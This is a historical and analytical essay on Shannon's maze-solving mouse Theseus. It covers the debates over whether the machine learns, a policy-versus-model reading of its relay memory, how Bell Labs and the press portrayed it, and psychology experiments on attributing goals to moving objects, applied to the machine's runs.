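Bigelow was the most persistent critic. He said that the homeostat "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". The ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson doubted that its hunting resembled the way invertebrates search, citing an ant looking for sugar on a table. Ashby answered that a threatened organism does take steps to return to its normal condition, and that animals from single-celled ones upwards were well known to make random trials in difficult situations. The radiologist Henry Quastler suggested that Ashby surely did not think random searching was the only method organisms had, but Ashby replied that he knew of no other.

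Bigelow then asked how finding an equilibrium at random was comparable to learning. "I don't think it matters," Ashby said. "Your opinion is as good as mine." Bigelow pressed him, asking what the machine did that was like what people call learning in an animal in a maze. He granted that the machine found a solution, but not that this meant it had learned anything. Ashby said that the word "learning", used objectively and without introspection, was based on observations of this sort.

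The zoologist J. Z. Young objected more precisely that a system which has learned must have different properties afterwards, and that the homeostat showed no such change of state. Ashby asked whether an animal behaves differently after it has learned something. When Bigelow agreed that it does, Ashby replied that the homeostat also behaves differently.

This was a good factual answer to Young, because the stepping switches end in new positions, so the same push on a magnet can have a different effect from before. But as a definition of learning it is far too broad, as Bigelow showed with the example of a box that has a ball bearing inside and a hole in the bottom. If someone keeps banging the box, the bearing eventually falls out. The box has then reached an equilibrium through random trials and behaves differently from then on. Pitts replied that the homeostat was "a bit better than that".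 He was right, because the bearing can fall out only once, while the homeostat will search for another setting if an experimenter disturbs it again.

The argument then turned to Shannon's machine, which the engineer Jerome Wiesner had already mentioned as coming close to a learning machine. McCulloch asked Bigelow whether he would call "Shannon's mechanical mouse" a learning device. "Surely," said Bigelow. Then the homeostat was one in just that sense, said McCulloch, since Shannon's mouse "learns how to run one maze". (The volume came out in 1953, after the press had made the mouse famous, so the word may be a later revision.)

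McCulloch was right to see a likeness between the homeostat and Shannon's finger machine. Each keeps an adjustment while conditions hold, but neither can put one aside and bring it back later. Suppose one setting in fifty is stable under one wiring of the homeostat, one in fifty under another, and none under both. If the experimenter keeps switching between the two wirings, the homeostat needs about fifty trials on average after each switch, and this number does not fall with repetition. IASLonline similarly says that the homeostat corrected deviations each time as if it had never done so before, and contrasts it with Shannon's machine, which kept its route. But Shannon's machine stores only one direction for each square, so if he alternated between two mazes, the second solution would overwrite the first wherever they differed.

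Still, Bigelow could have accepted the comparison and replied that the mouse has 25 separate entries in its memory, which together guide it to the goal from squares where it has never started. The homeostat finds one setting for everything, so it has less to transfer.

According to Malapi-Nelson, the group surrendered at the end of the session, recognizing that its own principles obliged it to accept Ashby's claim. The quoted exchanges only partly support this. Pitts said that the homeostat was a learning device, and McCulloch argued for it. Bigelow's concession was about the mouse, not the homeostat. Hutchinson agreed with Bateson that the machine's learning was roughly the sort found in an ecological system, but a critic might agree too, since few people think an ecological system learns as an animal does. Ashby called his talk "highly successful" in his diary, though he also noted Bigelow's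 insistence that random searching had no advantage over systematic searching.

Ashby wanted a machine that could do more than the homeostat. His next one, DAMS, used neon tubes that conducted only above a certain voltage, so that parts which had adapted could drop out of the circuit and keep their settings while the rest continued to adapt. This would have let the machine keep old solutions while it found new ones. He connected the parts at random. When DAMS had ten valves, he already found it "exceedingly difficult to understand", and in two years of watching he never saw it settle down. The notes on ashby.info from his 1952 American tour list Bell Laboratories, Shannon, and Wallace in Philadelphia on the itinerary and mention maze-solving machines, so he had opportunities to compare methods.

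### Shannon's definition

Shannon gave his own definition of learning the following year in *Computers and Automata*, after remarking that it was hard to define in a way that would satisfy all the interested parties. His definition uses an organism or machine, a class of environments it can be placed in, and a measure of success over periods that are short compared with its life. If success tends to improve with time across that class of environments, the machine is learning to adapt to them, relative to that measure. His example is a chess machine that wins more often the longer it plays, where the environments are its opponents and the measure is winning.

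Shannon avoided Ashby's difficulty by treating learning as a matter of degree. He proposed measuring it by the breadth and complexity of the class of environments to which a machine can adapt. Bigelow's box adapts to almost nothing except being banged, so it scores close to zero, and there is no need to decide where learning begins between the box and a rat.

Under this definition, whether Shannon's own machine learns also depends on which environments the investigator picks. It learns if the maze and goal stay the same while the starting square varies, because the number of moves falls, but not if every run uses a new maze, because it then never improves. The definition doesn't specify which class of environments is right, but it requires people who disagree to state which one they are using.

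Shannon now put the mouse's relays at about 110 and credited it with four abilities "at a very primitive level". It could solve problems by trial and error, repeat the solutions without the errors, add and correlate new information to a partial solution, and forget a solution that no longer applied. "Correlate" overstates what the mouse did, because no circuit compares the new directions with the old ones.

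He was stricter about machines that learn games. He joked that they were like the weather in Mark Twain's remark, because everybody talked about them and nobody did anything about them. He listed four methods for such machines: trial and error that keeps what succeeds, imitation of a better player, teaching by approval or correction, and analysis of their own mistakes to find general principles. Bigelow suggested a modest form of this self-analysis in 1951, when he proposed that the maze machine keep most of a route and look for the faulty step.

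Maurice Wilkes, a Cambridge computer designer whose article comes just before Shannon's in the same journal, raised a more basic objection using a program that prints figures and becomes more likely to repeat the ones its operator approves of. The operator can't teach it to print different figures after alternate signals, because the programmer did not allow for that. Wilkes thought such programs could learn only what their programmers had in mind, and that a program open to any kind of lesson would need entirely new ideas.

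Shannon's machine could learn an enormous number of mazes he had never seen, but it could not learn to visit two goals in turn, however much it practiced, because it stored only one direction for each square. That seems to me a limit on what it can learn rather than a reason to deny that it learns, and animals have such limits too.

### A habit or a map

In reinforcement learning, the modern study of how machines learn by trial and error from rewards, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. The fifty relays hold a policy π(*s*) = *a*, where *s* is the square the finger is in and *a* is north, west, south or east. With four choices in each of 25 squares, the memory can hold 4²⁵ = 2⁵⁰ different policies, or about a thousand million million. Under the goal strategy, the machine follows the policy and changes an entry only when a wall blocks the move.

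A model records where each action leads, for example that going east from b leads to c, going south from b leads to e, and a wall blocks the way north. A machine that had a model and could search it could work out a route before moving, and work out another if it were given f as the new goal. The finger machine has no model. Its sensor detects walls and its motors respond to them, but it stores only the direction in which the finger last left each square. Once the finger has moved on, the stored direction doesn't show whether another side of the square has a wall or an open passage that the finger didn't take.

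So the machine had habits, in roughly the sense Hull used for rats, but no map of the kind Tolman claimed rats have. The thirty-move trip to f is what we would expect from a habit. The machine had gone along the passage from b to e and f on its first run, but the directions it stored did not help it reach f.

Cordeschi quotes Hull as writing in 1930 that an organism carries about "a kind of replica of this world segment", a chain of internal responses that can run ahead of events. Hull thought this explained how animals anticipate. Shannon's machine lacked this ability. Its sensing finger had to be in a square before the circuit read the relays for that square, so the machine could never go through a route without physically travelling it.

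Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in the history chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, place the mouse among the early electromechanical demonstrations of trial-and-error learning, after Ross's machine of 1933, which they think may have been the first, and Walter's tortoise. They describe the maze itself as remembering the successful directions. The mouse belongs in this group, but "successful" needs a qualification, because in most reinforcement learning a reward changes the policy, as it changed the knobs in SNARC, whereas touching the goal did not change Shannon's direction memory.

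Sutton and Barto single out J. A. Deutsch's machine as having something in common with methods that use a model. Deutsch, a psychologist at Oxford, described it in "A Machine with Insight" (1954) and based it on a theory of animal behaviour he had published the year before. In that theory, an animal that passes one landmark after another forms links between the units that respond to them. When the animal is hungry, excitation starts at the unit for food and spreads along the links, weakening as it goes, and the animal heads for whichever landmark in reach has the most strongly excited unit. When it is thirsty, excitation starts at the unit for water instead, and the same links guide the animal to water.

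The links are not tied to a particular goal, so two routes learned separately can be combined wherever they share a landmark. The word "insight" in Deutsch's title refers to this ability. The links still form only a limited map, without distances or angles, which would not have helped Tolman's rats choose a path pointing towards food across open floor. But in the six-square maze, links between neighbouring squares would have been enough to take a machine from d to f in four moves once it had the goal's location.

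## How Bell Laboratories and the press described the mouse

Deutsch claimed in the title of his article that his machine had insight. Three years earlier, Hendrik Bode, the director of mathematics at Bell Laboratories, had described Shannon's machine far more plainly. On 4 March 1951, eleven days before the New York meeting opened, he wrote a charter for a company committee on digital computers. In it he said that a few rules about how the moving part leaves each square completely determine the maze solver's behavior. Sugimoto quotes the charter in translation and compares it with what Bell Laboratories told other readers about nearly the same circuit.

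### Papers for colleagues

Bode wanted the committee to stop regarding computers as machines for arithmetic. He argued that switching circuits follow logical rules and that the arithmetic they do is almost incidental, and he used the maze solver as an example. He also thought engineers should regard computers as, in some sense, the beginnings of thinking machines, so he had no general objection to mental vocabulary. He didn't need that vocabulary for the maze solver, because his point was that logical rules were enough to explain it.

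Five days later J. Meszar, who headed the switching department, went further in a memorandum about telephone equipment. He compared switching to Cinderella, because automatic computers had suddenly given it social standing among engineers. He wrote that a switching system receives information, analyses it, remembers it, makes logical decisions and finally acts. Engineers could evidently describe relays in such terms, even without a maze or anything shaped like an animal, when they wanted to claim more for their field.

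In a typescript from around 1950, Shannon stressed the memory circuit. Bell Laboratories encouraged its staff to apply for patents, and he listed the circuit's construction as a possible one, along with a machine that solves problems by trial and error and remembers the solution. Memory was a practical problem for a telephone company, and Shannon had written an unpublished paper in 1949 on how much of it an exchange needs. *The Man-Machines*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, reports that the mouse earned him and the company a patent, but the typescript lists only possible patent applications.

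Shannon later described Theseus with an audience in mind, rather than the lawyer who would read a patent list. He told a former teacher that it was "a demonstration device to make vivid" a machine's ability to solve a problem by trial and error and remember the solution.

AT&T's staff magazine, the *195 Bulletin*, gave the mouse one page under the title "Mighty (Memory) Mouse". Sugimoto dates the page to 1952 in one note and to June 1953 in the list of references. The passage Sugimoto translates is almost the same, sentence for sentence, as part of *Problem-solving electric mouse aids in improved telephone equipment research* (1952), the July report in *Electrical Engineering*. Both articles say that the mouse's "brain" uses the relays of dial telephone systems, that the mouse is meant to help improve telephone service, and that Bell already uses many of the same memory techniques in dial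 switching and automatic accounting. Most likely, both editors worked from the same company text. If so, the two articles are a single source for how Bell Laboratories wanted people to see the mouse.

### The magazines and the film

The first public account was a three-page article in the March 1952 issue of Popular Science, headlined "This mouse is smarter than you are". According to MIT Technology Review, the magazine gave the story top billing, above a guide to fixing houses and a feature on a hot rod. The headline is hard to take as a serious claim, since a reader looking down on the maze's 25 squares could trace a route without hitting a wall.

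Time followed on 19 May with "Mouse with a Memory". The article nearly always calls the mouse "he" and describes him as "cleverer than Theseus the Greek", who needed a ball of string because he could not trust his memory. At first the mouse "does not behave very intelligently", but on the second trip he "shows his talent". The article also says that he "isn't much of a mouse", that he has only a bar magnet inside him, and that his brains are relays under the floor.

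Anyone who finished the article therefore knew where the machinery was, but learned almost nothing about what its memory held. The writer still used mental language to explain the machinery, but applied it to the relays instead of the mouse, saying that they "remember all his successful moves". This is not quite accurate, because the relays store the last exit from each square, successful or not.

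The company's text for engineers is hardly more restrained. It puts "brain" in quotation marks, which Time left off, but it credits the mouse with a "man-made super-memory", which held fifty binary digits. It also describes the mouse as "instantly forgetting" each maze to make room for the next, but a few paragraphs later it says that after a change to the maze, the mouse will readily remember the parts of the path that are still good. The second statement is closer to the truth, since no circuit cleared the relays between mazes.

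The explanation of the mechanism in the full text, reprinted on Cyberneticzoo's page *1952*, begins with the electromagnet, which holds the mouse, turns it and backs it away from walls. In a sentence that follows, "it" keeps trying until it finds the goal, and in the next, "it" remembers the path. Grammatically, "it" could be the magnet or the mouse, but neither of them remembered the path.

Life published "A Better Mouse: A robot rodent masters mazes" on 28 July. The most informative part was its time-exposure photographs, which showed the mouse's path as a line of light, tangled on the first run and direct on the second. Popular Science had printed similar pictures, made by fitting a mouse with a lamp. These photographs are good evidence that the mouse's performance improved, the same kind of evidence that psychologists collected from rats, but they do not show the relays.

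The Bell film is the best source for how Shannon himself spoke to the public. MIT Technology Review dates it to 1952, but Vice's *Watch This 1950s Mechanical Mouse Memorize a Maze in Minutes* reports that AT&T was unsure of the year. Shannon says Theseus can learn from experience. He says solving a problem and remembering the solution involve "a certain level of mental activity, something akin, perhaps, to a brain". He explains that a small computing machine serves as the brain, and that he has put the brain cells, "if you like", behind a mirror.

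Shannon was more careful than the journalists. He uses "akin", "perhaps" and "if you like" to signal that the comparison is loose, and he opens the machine to show the relays. According to *The Man-Machines*, he would also point out that, strictly speaking, the maze was solving the mouse. But he also encourages viewers to identify with the mouse. When he walls it into a single square at the end, he remarks that "like the rest of us" Theseus occasionally finds himself in such a situation.

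### The telephone explanation

Time said that Shannon had not built the mouse just for fun. It compared telephone switching systems to labyrinths, and each call to a mouse that must reach the cheese in the shortest possible time. The comparison fits the search for a free path through an exchange, but not the need for the shortest time, because Shannon's machine never looked for a shorter route than the first it found. A remembered route would also be of little use to the next caller if another call was already using part of it.

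The mouse and the telephone exchange used the same kind of relays, and the company's text implies that the techniques came to the mouse from the telephone system. MIT Technology Review reports that insights from Theseus also let AT&T improve the memory and routing of its network, but it names no exchange or circuit that changed as a result. In the same article, AT&T's historian, Sheldon Hochheiser, says that Shannon built the machine at home because he wanted to. Betty Shannon, who wired the earliest prototype, recalled that they did the work at night.

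Bell Laboratories officially described the maze solver as an experiment in telephone switching. Sugimoto argues that it did so because it supported basic research freely as long as the work could contribute to communications, and because it urgently needed better switching. By 1955 the Bell System had more than 45 million telephones, over five times as many as in 1920. George Boehm, the science editor of Newsweek, repeated the official account in 1953 in the magazine *Computers and Automation*, where he called a telephone exchange an elaborate game-playing machine and Shannon's gadgets a testing ground for ideas about telephones.

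AT&T also had a legal reason to avoid publicly connecting the maze solver with computers. In 1949 the Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against AT&T and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric. The 1956 settlement barred the whole group, including Bell Laboratories, from selling computers to outsiders. Sugimoto finds it unsurprising that nobody at the company made the connection publicly in those years.

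By 1975 the company's account had changed. *Mission Communications*, Bell Laboratories' published history of itself, credited the mouse with prompting the company's researchers to use computers' logical power for more than numerical work. In the meantime the company had developed electronic exchanges that were effectively computers, and had worked with MIT and General Electric on the Multics operating system. Sugimoto concludes that the company reinterpreted an old telephone experiment to suit its new interests.

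The sources support a change of emphasis, but some earlier accounts did mention computers. In the film, made for the general public while the suit was still running, Shannon calls the relays a small computing machine. Time introduced him as a "Bell computer authority". The settlement came four years after the mouse became famous, so in 1952 the company could have feared such a restriction but was not yet under it.

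*The Man-Machines* suggests that AT&T's managers had a different worry. The government had allowed the company large profits and a good deal of freedom, and they did not want to be seen spending those profits on a toy mouse. This explanation fits the film better, since Shannon mentions computing openly but stops to assure viewers that Bell Laboratories is concerned with improving their telephone system. The two explanations are compatible, because a company facing an antitrust suit has reason to avoid looking either frivolous or like a computer manufacturer.

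Bode's charter also complicates the 1975 story. Bode, a senior mathematician at Bell Laboratories, did connect the maze solver with the logical use of computers, but in 1951, when the machine still had a finger. He used the maze solver to illustrate one of several reasons for his view of computers, which is weak support for the claim that the machine inspired anybody.

### How the mouse became machine learning

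Writers outside the company grouped the mouse with computers well before 1975. When Shannon was 41, Time's *Bright Spectrum* mentioned the mouse just after quoting him on the challenge of making a machine simulate the human mind. He also demonstrated the mouse in an educational film, *Thinking Machines*, which also showed a computer playing chess and compared computers with the brain. The Computer History Museum's *Alex Bernstein plays computer chess on the IBM 704* (1958) gives the film's date. The museum's catalogue calls Shannon's exhibit a "learning" machine, in quotation marks.

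Later descriptions drop the quotation marks. MIT Technology Review calls Theseus one of the world's first examples of machine learning, and an exhibition text, Uncanny Values' *Theseus (Maze-solving mechanical Mouse)*, says it is widely seen as one of the earliest. Nokia Bell Labs, which now owns the laboratory's name, says the mouse demonstrated early concepts of AI and machine learning. IEEE REACH's *Claude Shannon* (2023) lists the Bell film under a new title, "Claude Shannon Demonstrates Machine Learning, Theseus".

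Theseus can fairly be called "one of the first" examples of machine learning if the term means that a machine's performance on a task improves with experience. Calling it the first would overlook Ross's machines of the 1930s. The MIT Alumni Association's *Claude Shannon* calls Theseus the first artificial intelligence mouse to navigate a maze, which may be correct only because Ross's machine was a mechanical rat.

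The label does more harm when it leads writers to credit the relays with the abilities of later machines. Vice says that the circuits create "a mental map of the maze", but they stored no map. The AT&T executive Mazin Gilbert told MIT Technology Review that Theseus "inspired the whole field of AI". Shannon did help to found the field, but his role is poor evidence of the mouse's influence, because he was also writing about chess programs and helped to organize the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which historians usually treat as the start of artificial intelligence.

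### From finger to mouse

A headline like the one in Popular Science is hard to imagine above a picture of a metal finger. Shannon kept much the same circuit when he rebuilt the machine, but the descriptions show that the body was far from the only thing that changed, so comparing the two versions is not a natural experiment on how a machine's body affects what people attribute to it.

| Description | Body | Readers or audience | Mental terms |
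|---|---|---|---|
| Bode's charter, March 1951 | Finger | Company committee | None for the maze solver |
| Macy discussion, March 1951 | Finger | Invited scientists | "remembers", "neurosis" |
| Time, May 1952 | Mouse | General public | "talent", "brains", "remember" |
| *Electrical Engineering*, July 1952 | Mouse | Engineers | "brain", "super-memory" |
| Bell film, about 1952 | Mouse | General public | "brain", "mental activity" |

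The comparison most needs a description of a finger written for the general public, but no row has one. The date and purpose of the descriptions also changed along with the audience. Bode was writing to persuade colleagues about computers, while Bell's publicity and the magazines had to hold the public's attention.

The largest contrast in the table is between its first two rows, which are about the same machine. In the same month, a mathematician described it without any mental terms and a roomful of scientists used them freely. The editors of the Macy volume called the finger machine "Shannon's innocent rat". They thought it fascinated people because its mechanics resembled what certain learning theorists believed about rats, but they denied that it looked much like a rat. There was no mouse at the meeting, so *The Man-Machines* wrongly treats the name as a demotion from mouse to rat.

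The press also called Ross and Smith's 1935 machine a rat, although it looked like a roller skate. *Mechanical Rat Finds Way in Maze* records that when a reporter asked about the machine's practical value, Smith said that they hardly knew. So a machine could get an animal's name without looking like the animal or having a telephone company to publicize it. The maze may have been enough to suggest the name, since people knew that psychologists put rats in mazes.

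The way people described the machine may also have influenced the body Shannon gave it. He had already named the machine after a Greek hero and thought of giving it a mouse while it still had a finger. He presumably carved the mouse because he, or people he knew, already saw the finger's movements as an animal's. If so, the mouse is partly a result of people attributing animal behavior to the machine, and its effect on later observers is harder to separate from whatever made Shannon choose it.

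The mouse's appearance may still have affected how people responded to it, and the magazines' tone makes this plausible. Measuring the effect would require showing similar audiences the same runs with the same commentary and changing only the body, the kind of control that psychologists use in experiments with moving shapes. Shannon's second machine was well suited to this because a plain block with the same magnet, wheels and copper whiskers would have taken exactly the same path as the mouse with its button eyes and pipe-cleaner tail.

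## Experiments on when people see goals in moving objects

By the time Shannon built his mouse, psychologists already knew that people can see characters in much simpler objects. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film about two and a half minutes long in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. They cut the figures out of cardboard, laid them on a glass plate and shifted them slightly between exposures.

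### Two triangles and a disc

Thirty-four undergraduate women watched the film twice and wrote down what happened in it. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 wrote about living things, usually people and in two cases birds. Nineteen women told a connected story, typically one in which two men fight over a woman. Even the woman who used geometrical terms called the large triangle "he" near the end, when she described it moving about rapidly inside the rectangle before breaking through the sides.

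Another 36 women all treated the figures as people, but Heider and Simmel had told them to. Their answers are still useful because they agree closely. Thirty-five used words such as "aggressive" or "bully" for the large triangle, and 33 said that the disc went into the house for protection or to get away from the fight. At that point, the disc simply moves inside. When the large triangle makes the same movement soon afterwards, viewers in the first group who gave a reason wrote that it was going in after the disc. The two movements were the same, so viewers got the motives from the surrounding events.

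Another 44 women had similar instructions but saw the film backwards. All except two again described human actions, though their stories varied much more. One was about parents arguing over a child, another about a prisoner and his executioner. The backward film shows the same shapes moving along the same paths, so the order of events must have produced much of the agreement about the original.

Viewers also agreed that whenever a triangle and the door moved together, the triangle was pushing or pulling the door. Heider and Simmel thought this was because the door never moved unless something was touching it, while the triangles and the disc moved by themselves throughout the film. They expected that if the door had moved by itself and the triangle had not, viewers would have said that the door pushed the triangle, but they did not make that film. Their explanation fits Shannon's maze well,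 because the finger moves and the walls stay put. A spectator will therefore treat the finger as the source of the action, although the circuit that directs it is somewhere else.

The film has an obvious weakness as evidence about relays in a maze, because Heider and Simmel designed it to look like a fight and a chase and made no comparison film in which the same shapes moved at random. They also never asked the women whether they thought a triangle could want anything. Someone who writes that the triangle chases the disc may just be using the shortest description. Heider and Simmel did this themselves when they listed the scenes, because they found a purely geometrical description "too complicated and too difficult to understand". The effect itself seems solid, since *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, a review of how people come to see human qualities in things, reports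 that later researchers replicated it with adults and children.

### What infants expect of a moving box

College students have seen cartoons and know how to tell a story about a triangle. Infants lack that experience, but they can't answer questions, so experimenters time how long they look. An infant who has watched the same event several times gets bored and looks away sooner. If the infant then looks longer at one changed event than at another, the experimenters infer that the infant did not expect the event that held its attention longer.

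*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) used this method to study whether one-year-olds judge a path by how well it serves a goal. According to the summary of this line of work in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009), infants who have seen a shape take an efficient path to a target expect it to take the most efficient path available when the surroundings change, rather than simply repeat its old movement.

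A newer control experiment in *Young Children's Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent's Utility* found the same preference for efficient paths. After one figure cleared another's way to an object, 24 twelve-month-olds watched the second figure approach it. They looked longer when that figure took a needless detour. The result was about 324 times more probable if infants look longer at detours than under the alternative hypothesis. But infants in the preceding experiment, who saw the same introductory scenes, had given no sign of understanding that one figure was helping the other. Expecting a figure to go straight to its target may therefore require much less than understanding what it wants.

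Shannon's machine would fail the infants' test. The maze with a closed loop shows how, if it starts with walls between A and D and between H and G:

```
B — A — H
|
C — D — G
```

The finger learns the route A, B, C, D, G, which is the only way to the goal, G. If Shannon then removes the wall between A and D, the finger could reach G in two moves. It still takes four, because no wall blocks its stored directions. An infant who has come to expect efficient movement should look longer at this run than at one where the finger takes the short cut.

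In *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?*, Luo and Baillargeon (2005) asked whether a moving object has to look human for infants to see it as having a goal. On one theory, infants learn about goals from people and only later extend the idea to other things. On a rival theory, they have a special system for reasoning about goals, which can be triggered by anything with the right features, such as moving by itself. Luo and Baillargeon tested five-month-olds, the youngest infants known to see goals in human actions.

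Luo and Baillargeon adapted a method that Woodward introduced in 1998. An infant repeatedly sees something approach one of two objects, and the experimenter then swaps the objects' positions. If the infant looks longer at an approach to the other object than at an approach to the original object in its new place, the infant has apparently linked the movement to an object and not just to a side. Infants responded this way to a self-propelled box in two experiments, and Luo and Baillargeon concluded that infants attribute goals to anything they identify as an agent.

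This result does not apply directly to Shannon's machine, because his maze contained only one goal. Luo and Baillargeon found that when the box at first had only one object to approach, the infants showed no expectation about where it would go once a second object appeared. The researchers thought the infants had seen a goal but couldn't tell which of the two objects the box would prefer.

Hernik and Southgate, in *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers*, suspected instead that a straight approach to a lone object gives infants too little reason to see a goal. They showed 32 nine-month-olds an animated red block that took a roundabout path to a single object. Half of the infants saw a brick wall in the block's way, and the other half saw the same path with no wall. The familiar object then moved to the opposite side, and a second object appeared in its old position.

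Of the 16 infants who had seen the wall, 12 looked longer when the block went to the new object, compared with 7 of the other 16. The infants took a bend in the path as evidence of a goal only when the block had something to go round. The groups were small, and the experimenters excluded 19 more infants for reasons such as fussiness, but the comparison is unusually neat because the block moved identically in both conditions.

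Whether an object moves by itself probably matters less to seeing a goal in it than people suppose. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that infants only a couple of days old already turn towards shapes whose movement suggests they are alive. Luo, Kaufman and Baillargeon (2009), in *Young Infants' Reasoning About Physical Events Involving Inert and Self-Propelled Objects*, found that infants of about five or six months were surprised when a box reversed direction on its own if they had seen evidence that it was inert, but not if they had seen it move itself. Both results concern what infants think an object can do, rather than whether they see a goal in it. *Domain-specific perceptual causality in children depends on the spatio-temporal configuration* cites a series of findings that a simple movement without an outside cause is neither sufficient nor necessary for infants to see a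 goal.

### Working backwards from a path to a goal

Baker and colleagues turned the idea of an efficient path into a calculation. Planning starts with a goal and works out a path. They proposed that an observer runs this in reverse, asking of each possible goal how likely somebody who had it would be to take the path just seen. They call this inverse planning, and it uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

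P(goal | path, maze) ∝ P(path | goal, maze) × P(goal | maze)

The probability of a goal after seeing the path is proportional to the probability that somebody with that goal would take that path, multiplied by how probable the goal seemed beforehand. The sign ∝ means that the results for all the candidate goals must still be scaled to add up to 1.

The calculation also needs the probability of a path. Baker and colleagues assume that the mover knows the maze and usually, but not always, takes the best step. In a maze where every move costs the same, the probability of taking step *a* from a given square is

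P(*a*) = e^(−β*c*(*a*)) / Σ e^(−β*c*(*a*′))

where *c*(*a*) is the number of moves to the goal if the mover starts with *a* and takes the shortest way after that. The sum covers every step available from the square. The number β sets how reliable the mover is. If β is zero, it picks steps at random, and as β grows it almost always takes the shortest path.

Shannon's machine on its first run in the six-square maze makes a good example:

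```
a — b — c
|   |
d   e — f
```

Suppose an observer thinks the goal must be c or f, with equal probability. The finger goes from d to a to b. The observer learns nothing from these moves, because they are on the way to both squares. With β set to 1, the possible steps from b compare as follows.

| Step from b | Moves to c | Moves to f | Probability if the goal is c | Probability if the goal is f |
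|---|---|---|---|---|
| East to c | 1 | 4 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| South to e | 3 | 2 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| West to a | 3 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The finger goes south, which raises the probability that its goal is f from 0.5 to 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.11), or about 0.88. The next move, from e to f, raises it to 0.98, so the observer is now nearly certain of the wrong goal. The finger then leaves f, which it would not do if f were its goal, so c is the only candidate left.

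### How well the model matched people

Baker and colleagues compared this kind of calculation with human judgments in three experiments. In the first, 16 people from MIT's pool of volunteers watched a small circle move through a grid of 17 by 9 squares, leaving a trail. The grid contained three marked goals, A, B and C, and a wall that was either solid or had a gap. Each animation paused partway along the path, and the viewers rated how likely each goal was. The experiment used 99 such animations.

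B lay in the lower right-hand corner, beyond the wall. When the circle went round a solid wall, viewers thought it about equally likely to be heading for A or B. When the wall had a gap and the circle still went round, they rated B a less likely goal, presumably because a circle heading for B would have gone through the gap.

In the second experiment, 16 people saw a whole path and then judged what the circle's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw complete journeys to a goal and predicted the route from a new starting place. Baker and colleagues tested four models on each task. In one, the mover had a single fixed goal. In another, the goal could change on the way, and in a third, the mover could stop at an intermediate place. The simplest inferred the goal only from the direction of the latest move. The table gives the average correlation between each model and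 people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Intermediate stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best correlations are very high, but they make the theory look slightly better supported than it is. In the first experiment, the rule that looks only at the latest move does almost as well as the best planning model, because most paths point fairly clearly at one goal. The case for inverse planning depends on a smaller set of animations in which the latest moves fitted A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B if the circle had earlier gone round the wall instead of through the gap, and the simple rule could not reproduce that difference.

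The best model also varies by task. A model that lets the goal change works best for the first two tasks, while one with an intermediate stop works best for the last. Baker and colleagues guarded against overfitting within each experiment, but they had no model that chose the right kind of goal for all three. Their results are strong evidence that people compare a path with the routes that were available, but weaker evidence for any particular account of what people think a goal is.

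The instructions to viewers are the most important limit on applying these results to Shannon's machine. Baker and colleagues told their viewers that the circles were members of an intelligent alien species, so the viewers only had to decide which goal each alien had. Shannon's audience knew where the goal was, because he had marked it with a piece of metal. They had to decide, if they thought about it at all, whether the machine was pursuing anything.

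### Predictions for the wandering run and the direct run

The experiments so far used films and animations, so anything they imply about people watching Shannon's machine is a prediction. Baker and colleagues sketched how to extend their approach to whether something is an agent at all, by comparing how well an intentional and an unintentional account explain its movements. This comparison can be made on a small scale in the six-square maze. The intentional account is the planner from the example, with c as its goal and β equal to 1, and the unintentional account is something that leaves each square by a random exit.

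On the first run, the finger goes d, a, b, e, f, e, b, c. The planner would take that path with a probability of about 0.008 and the random walker with a probability of 1/72, or about 0.014, so the run favours the random walker by 1.8 to 1. The second run is direct: d, a, b, c. Its probability is 0.69 for the planner and 1/6 for the random walker, which favours the planner by 4.2 to 1. A viewer who began undecided and saw both runs should lean towards the planner by about 2.3 to 1, and another direct run would raise this to nearly 10 to 1.

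The prediction is that people will talk about goals much more after the second run than after the first. The metal goal piece and the direction memory's wiring are the same on both runs, so the increase would come entirely from the mouse's path. If viewers talked about goals just as much during the first run, it would suggest that they were responding mostly to the marked goal, the maze or Shannon's commentary.

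The calculation assumes that the mover knows the maze, which is unfair to the first run. On that run the finger keeps hitting walls, which nobody would do in a room they could see. A viewer who notices this can suppose that the finger is looking for c without knowing where the walls are. The viewer can then see the first run as a search, the second as showing knowledge, and the difference between them as learning. Baker and colleagues outlined a version of their theory in which a mover's beliefs depend on what it can perceive, but did not test it in these experiments.

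Viewers may also revise their account of the first run once they have seen how it ends. When people judged earlier goals in the second experiment, the model that best fit their judgments allowed goals to change much more readily than the best-fitting model in the first experiment. Someone who looks back on the first run may well say that the finger was heading for f and then changed its mind, although the machine had no relay that could hold f as a destination.

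In their third experiment, Baker and colleagues found that people became more confident that a place mattered to the circle when the circle passed through it from several starting points. Shannon's machine could likewise run its finger to the goal from any square the finger had visited. Three direct runs from three different squares should give viewers a stronger impression of a goal than three identical runs, which look more mechanical.

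The same finding predicts that viewers would misread the finger's route in the maze where Shannon has opened a short cut from A to D. The finger still goes through B and C, but only because its memory holds an old direction. Viewers in the third experiment took a large, repeated departure from the shortest route as a sign that the circle meant to visit somewhere on the way, so they should also think that the finger means to visit B or C.

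### Predictions for the loop

The loop arises when Shannon blocks the learned route between D and G:

```
B — A — H
|   |   |
C — D   G
```

A planner that wanted G and knew the maze would usually go through H. It would complete a lap of A, B, C and D with a probability of about 0.006, compared with 1/24 for a random walker, so each lap favors random walking over a goal at G by about 7.5 to 1. But random walking is a poor explanation too, because the chance of six identical laps in a row is one in 24⁶, or about one in 190 million.

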